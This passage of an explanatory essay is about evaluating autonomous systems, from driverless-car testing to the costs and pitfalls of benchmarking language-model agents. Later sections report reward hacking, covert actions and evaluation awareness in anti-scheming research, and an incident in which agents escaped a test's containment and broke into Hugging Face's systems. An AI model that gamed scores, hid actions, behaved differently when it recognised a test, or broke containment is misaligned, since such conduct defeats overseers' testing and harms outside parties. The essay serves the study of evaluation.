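$$\hat r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if simulated mile $i$ ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, $p(x_i)$ is how often that mile's situation occurs on real roads, and $q(x_i)$ is how often it occurs in the test. In the example, each crash has a weight of 1/10,000, so 100 crashes in 10,000 simulated miles give the correct rate of one crash per million miles.

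Real traffic is harder because a dangerous situation can develop over many seconds and involve several vehicles. In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the simulated drivers around the tested car to choose when to do something dangerous. These drivers learn nothing from uneventful moments, which make up nearly all ordinary driving, so the researchers removed those moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. They then tested a real automated car on physical tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic. They report that the method makes evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

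At those rates, 275 million miles would shrink to between 2,750 and 275,000. But the study estimated crash rates in modelled traffic, not death rates on real roads.

The main objection is that $p$ comes from a model of how people drive. If drivers in a new city cut in every 2,000 miles instead of every 10,000, the true crash rate in the example is five times the estimate, and further testing won't reveal the error. The supervised stage can help, because cut-ins are much more frequent than crashes. A million miles in the new city would contain about 100 cut-ins at the original rate, enough to measure their frequency to within about 10%. But if the model leaves out a situation, such as a car whose software registers it as blocking a school bus, the test won't include it.

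### Chosen places and changing software

At four million miles a week, Waymo would need about 69 weeks to drive 275 million miles with one version of its software, but it introduced both the faulty release and the correction between August and November 2025. Its crash analysis pools the miles from every version, because splitting them would leave too few for each. Researchers often do the same for other safety technology, such as automatic emergency braking. The pooled average fairly describes past performance, but it can hide a new fault, and even one serious enough to matter might not show up until many more miles have been driven.

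The operator also decides where and when its cars drive. The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to the company. If Waymo had agreed, the violations would have become rarer without any improvement in the policy. Similarly, if an operator opens only in cities where its tests go well, its record will look better than its performance would be in the cities it has put off.

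These choices don't undermine the finding, based on past driving in real environments, that Waymo's cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the areas where both drove. Using that finding to forecast crash rates in Minneapolis in January requires also assuming that snow, local drivers and the next software release won't make much difference. An operator could start testing that assumption by publishing a predicted crash rate before it opens in each new city, then reporting the actual rate for the first few million miles.

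## Language-model agents in environments they were not trained on

A language-model agent that fixes software or books flights can run thousands of rollouts without anyone resetting the test environment by hand, because a computer can restore a saved copy automatically. This isn't possible for a car tested on city streets. The policy here is the model together with its *harness*, the program that gives the model its observations, carries out its actions and controls how much of the earlier interaction stays in its input.

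### Where the money goes

Testing $A$ agents on $T$ tasks, with $m$ runs of each, costs roughly

$$\text{cost} = T\,(b + h) + A\,T\,m\,(f + v)$$

Here $b$ is the cost of building and checking a task, $h$ the cost of measuring how well people do on it, $f$ the model fee for one run, and $v$ the cost of reviewing a run. The evaluator pays $b$ and $h$ once per task and can spread them over every agent tested, until the tasks become too easy or leak.

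The fees for testing language-model agents can be low. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine sets of tasks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 rollouts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. A robot that took four minutes per rollout would have needed about 1,450 hours to do as many. Using hundreds of virtual machines at once cut the time for an evaluation from weeks to hours.

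Costs vary widely around this average. Testing an agent cost $13 on average on the cheapest set and over $450 on the most expensive, which involves using websites. The team left its most expensive model out of the website tasks because it expected a bill of about $20,000. On the same tasks, one combination of model and harness cost $171 and another $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two points. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight of these sets at about $800.

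Harder tasks cost far more. In September 2026, the research institute Epoch AI tested five models on 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none. The Wilson interval for Astra's success rate is 1% to 10%. Each model had only one attempt per problem, so the difference between two successes and none could easily be luck.

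Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets. Astra solved three more problems, and each solution cost more than $300. The score of 3% therefore depends on the spending limit, much as a robot's success rate depends on when the operator ends the rollout. All the attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved, although the successful attempts cost $47 to $1,384 each. Most of the money was spent on failed attempts, including 172 at problems that Astra never solved.

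Testing language-model agents still takes human work, because people have to review the runs. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task (in skilled human working time) at which the model should succeed half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, six for each task. The runs should take a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks, tasks need repairs, and people have to check suspicious runs for *reward hacking*, where the agent gets the score without doing the task.

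As with homes, adding new tasks improves the estimate more than repeating the same ones. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent has a 50% chance of success on each run of a mixed task, two thirds of the variance comes from differences between tasks. Running each task six times instead of once would then reduce the variance of the average by only 28%, while using six times as many tasks would reduce it by 83%.

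Long tasks are scarce because they take a lot of work to build and time. In January, METR (2026) had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. In another study, METR assumed that skilled labour costs $150 an hour, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. At that rate, a single eight-hour attempt at each of the other 26 tasks would cost about $31,000. Measuring reliable times would cost more, because each task needs several successful attempts and many take longer than eight hours.

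The shortage of hard tasks matters most for the best models. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's time-horizon estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so there were too few failures to show the limit of its ability.

In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title also says the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some of these tasks need human judges, which raises $v$. In one such task, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the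 results useful. Evaluators therefore probably can't yet hand over the design of test environments to the agents.

### When the test is in the training data

Developers of large language models seldom publish their training data, so unlike the CoinRun experimenters, an outside evaluator usually can't tell whether a task is new to the agent.

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of programming agents. It has 500 problems from public software projects, each with hidden tests that check the agent's fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that an earlier model had often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws. For example, some tests rejected correct fixes because they required a specific function name that was missing from the problem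 description.

OpenAI also had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. For at least some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the text. Google's model did so given only a problem's identification number.

Flawed tests lower the score, while leaks raise it. The audit found about 82 flawed problems. An agent that failed all of these and solved everything else would score 83.6%, and the best published score was 80.9%. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the problem text didn't call for, and the model's written reasoning attributed it to the project's release notes. Near the top of the scale, a gain of a few points could come from remembering leaked material as easily as from greater skill.

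OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, where leaks seemed rarer. The best score on its public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI then audited that test too.

One protection against models having learned the answers is to use tasks that nobody had solved when they were trained. When Epoch AI chose its 68 Erdős problems in August 2026, none had a known solution. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI, 17 had been solved, all after the latest published training cutoff of any tested model. A model with a later cutoff could have learned those solutions, so a fair comparison would have to leave out those 17 problems, a quarter of the test.

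Another protection is to keep tasks secret, but whoever funds them may get access. OpenAI funded an earlier mathematics test, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and had access to 28 of its 48 problems and their solutions. Epoch AI withheld the other 20. Comparing a model's scores on the two groups could reveal only a large leak, because at a success rate of 50%, the margin of error on the 20 withheld problems is 22 percentage points.

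Answers can also leak during the test. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which an agent on the open web came across the published answer. They also found that one customer-service harness contained examples from the test, and had to discard that harness's results after paying for the runs. Success rates alone would not have revealed these problems, which they caught by having a language model search the rollout records.

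### ARC-AGI-3: games kept out of sight

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, designed ARC-AGI-3 around this difficulty. The agent plays a simple game on a grid of coloured cells and has to work out the rules and the aim without instructions. The designers allowed no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so general knowledge should be little help.

According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), hiding the test tasks was not enough in the foundation's earlier benchmarks, because a developer could generate millions of similar puzzles and train on those. The hidden puzzles would then be new draws from a familiar range, like new CoinRun levels. The foundation suspects that this happened, whether on purpose or not. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt contained neither the code nor the benchmark's name.

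ARC-AGI-3 therefore has 25 public games and 110 hidden ones, which are harder and deliberately share few rules with the public games. The foundation uses half of the hidden games to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of a leak, and guards the other half more closely for its competition. The designers also checked that games differed enough from each other. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and be less than half as long as two separate solutions.

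The human baseline came from 486 members of the public, who tried 414 candidate games. Ten people attempted each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished it. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that somebody solved each one, and an average player would score much lower. Each participant received at least $115 per session, so their fees alone came to at least about $56,000.

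The score compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number a fairly good human player took. If the human finished a level in $h$ actions and the agent finished it in $a$, the agent gets $(h/a)^2$, up to a cap. It gets nothing for a level it doesn't finish, and later levels count for more. The score isn't a success rate, since an agent that finished every level with 26% more actions than the human baseline would score 63%.

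In March 2026, the best model scored 0.5% on the hidden games used for commercial models. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The two headline figures also come from different settings for how much the model reasons before acting. Here are the results at matching settings, with the cost of each test to the nearest thousand dollars:

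| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's context features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

The difference comes from memory. With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other harness also preserved its private reasoning between actions and condensed long histories into summaries. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at that time discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Changing both settings raised its score on the public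 games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

OpenAI has an interest in the higher figures, but ARC Prize reported the Astra results itself, and the policy is different in the two cases. The second column is the relevant one for a company that will use Astra with OpenAI's memory features. The first is better for comparing models from several developers, because every model gets the same harness there. It is a mistake to compare a figure from one column with a figure from the other. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes many reports, including its own, that compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness.

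Even that rise is large, but it doesn't show how unfamiliar the games were to Astra. Secrecy prevents a model from memorizing the hidden games, but practice on thousands of similar games would still help. ARC Prize tries to account for such practice, but an outsider can't rule it out without access to the training data. ARC Prize also notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

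### Training in some environments and testing in others

Researchers can work around the problem of unknown training data by doing the last stage of training themselves and measuring its effect in environments they kept out of that stage. They still don't know everything the model learned earlier.

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained a fairly small model on two tasks and then tested it with a rule changed in each. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a street-navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and then had to use left and right.

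| Test under the changed rule | Before further training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, success rate | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Navigation, correct steps | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |

Reinforcement learning improved performance under the changed rules, while training on example answers nearly eliminated it. In navigation, the improvement is larger over a whole route than at a single step because mistakes accumulate. If steps were independent, the model would complete a ten-step route without error 12% of the time before reinforcement learning and 43% afterwards. But only one rule changed, and performance in the card game improved by only 3.5 points. This is decent evidence that the gains transfer to a modified task, but weak evidence that they transfer to a new kind of work.

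Hand-built harnesses can also fail to transfer. The ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of its public games, then tried them on public games the researchers hadn't seen. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another, so an average of the two scores would not reflect its performance on either.

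*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, examines conduct instead of skill. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model to follow written rules against covert actions, such as secretly withholding information from the user, then tested it on 26 evaluations that differed from the training environments. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the researchers could not rule out that the model's awareness of being tested explained part of the improvement. In its written reasoning, the model often noted that it was probably in a test, and covert actions became less common when the researchers increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it.

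### When the agent recognizes a test

*Evaluation awareness* means that an agent distinguishes tests from real use. It is a problem of environment distributions, because an environment that looks like a test can affect the agent's behaviour, and such environments are common in testing but rare in use.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an agent breaks a company's rules in 0.5% of rollouts when it classifies its environment as a test and in 10% otherwise. If it classifies 80% of the test environments as tests, the evaluator will measure 2.4%. If it classifies only 5% of real jobs as tests, the rate in deployment will be about 9.5%.

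An evaluator who knew which rollouts the agent had recognized as tests could reweight the results, as with the tables. The agent's written reasoning sometimes shows that it has recognized a test. While GPT-5.2 worked on the SWE-bench problem with the missing parameter, it wrote, "Hidden tests will check new behavior." But an agent may recognize a test without writing anything about it, so counting such remarks gives only a lower bound on the number of rollouts it recognized.

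Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured recognition of tests more directly in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They showed models 1,000 prompts and records from tests and real use and asked which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an *AUC* of 0.83, meaning it had an 83% chance of rating a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and people reached 0.92. Newer models may well do better. However, these models were asked to tell tests from real use, and an agent busy with a task might not apply the distinction.

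Whether an agent recognizes that it is being tested matters less when the test measures only skill. ARC-AGI-3's prompt begins by telling the model that it is playing a game and has to win, which probably does little harm as long as the agent tries to win. Recognition matters a great deal in a test of honesty or obedience, which is meant to show what the agent does when nothing suggests that anyone is checking.

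More realistic tests would help measure both conduct and skill. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* stresses that METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, and METR acknowledges this. A program can score the tasks, no other agents take part, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. METR has found that success rates drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks agents can handle are much shorter in real work than on benchmarks. Those companies' jobs differ from METR's tasks in many ways besides tidiness, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from tidiness.

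Evaluators can make a test realistic by basing it on a real event. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new evaluation modelled on a security incident. Real events supply details that a test designer might not invent, but a later model may recognize a well-publicized incident from its training data. Evaluators can check the realism of any such test by mixing its records with records of real jobs and asking a model to tell them apart. An AUC near 0.5 would suggest that this model cannot do so better than chance, though another model might.

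### Keeping the agent inside the test

The incident that OpenAI copied happened in July 2026, when containment failed during a cybersecurity evaluation and OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A table-clearing arm that fails a test may break a plate in the laboratory, but an agent with a network connection can harm people who never agreed to take part. Evaluators of such agents therefore have to pay for isolation and monitoring as well as model fees.

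Isolation also makes the test less like real use. The models that attempted the Erdős problems had no internet access, which kept them from looking up new solutions, but they had an offline collection of mathematics papers that was a good substitute for a library. An agent that books flights needs working copies of airline websites, which somebody has to build, keep up to date and make realistic enough not to reveal that it is a test. Testing on the open web avoids that work, but the agent may find leaked answers or make real bookings. Kapoor and colleagues found agents using the wrong credit card to pay for flights, which would have been a costly mistake outside a test.

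Seeing no escape attempts in testing is only limited evidence that an agent won't make one. ARC Prize gave Astra an isolated environment in which it could run its own code and saw no sign that it tried to break out. If an evaluator saw no attempt in 1,000 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three, or about 65 attempts in a project the size of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. A new model or harness would need a new count because it would be a different policy.

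Containment can hide an agent's failures, just as a safety driver can hide a driverless car's failures by taking over before a crash. If a firewall blocks an agent's attempt to reach an outside system and the agent then finishes its task, an automatic scorer will record a success. The evaluator has to log the blocked attempt and count it separately, because the same agent may later run somewhere without that firewall.
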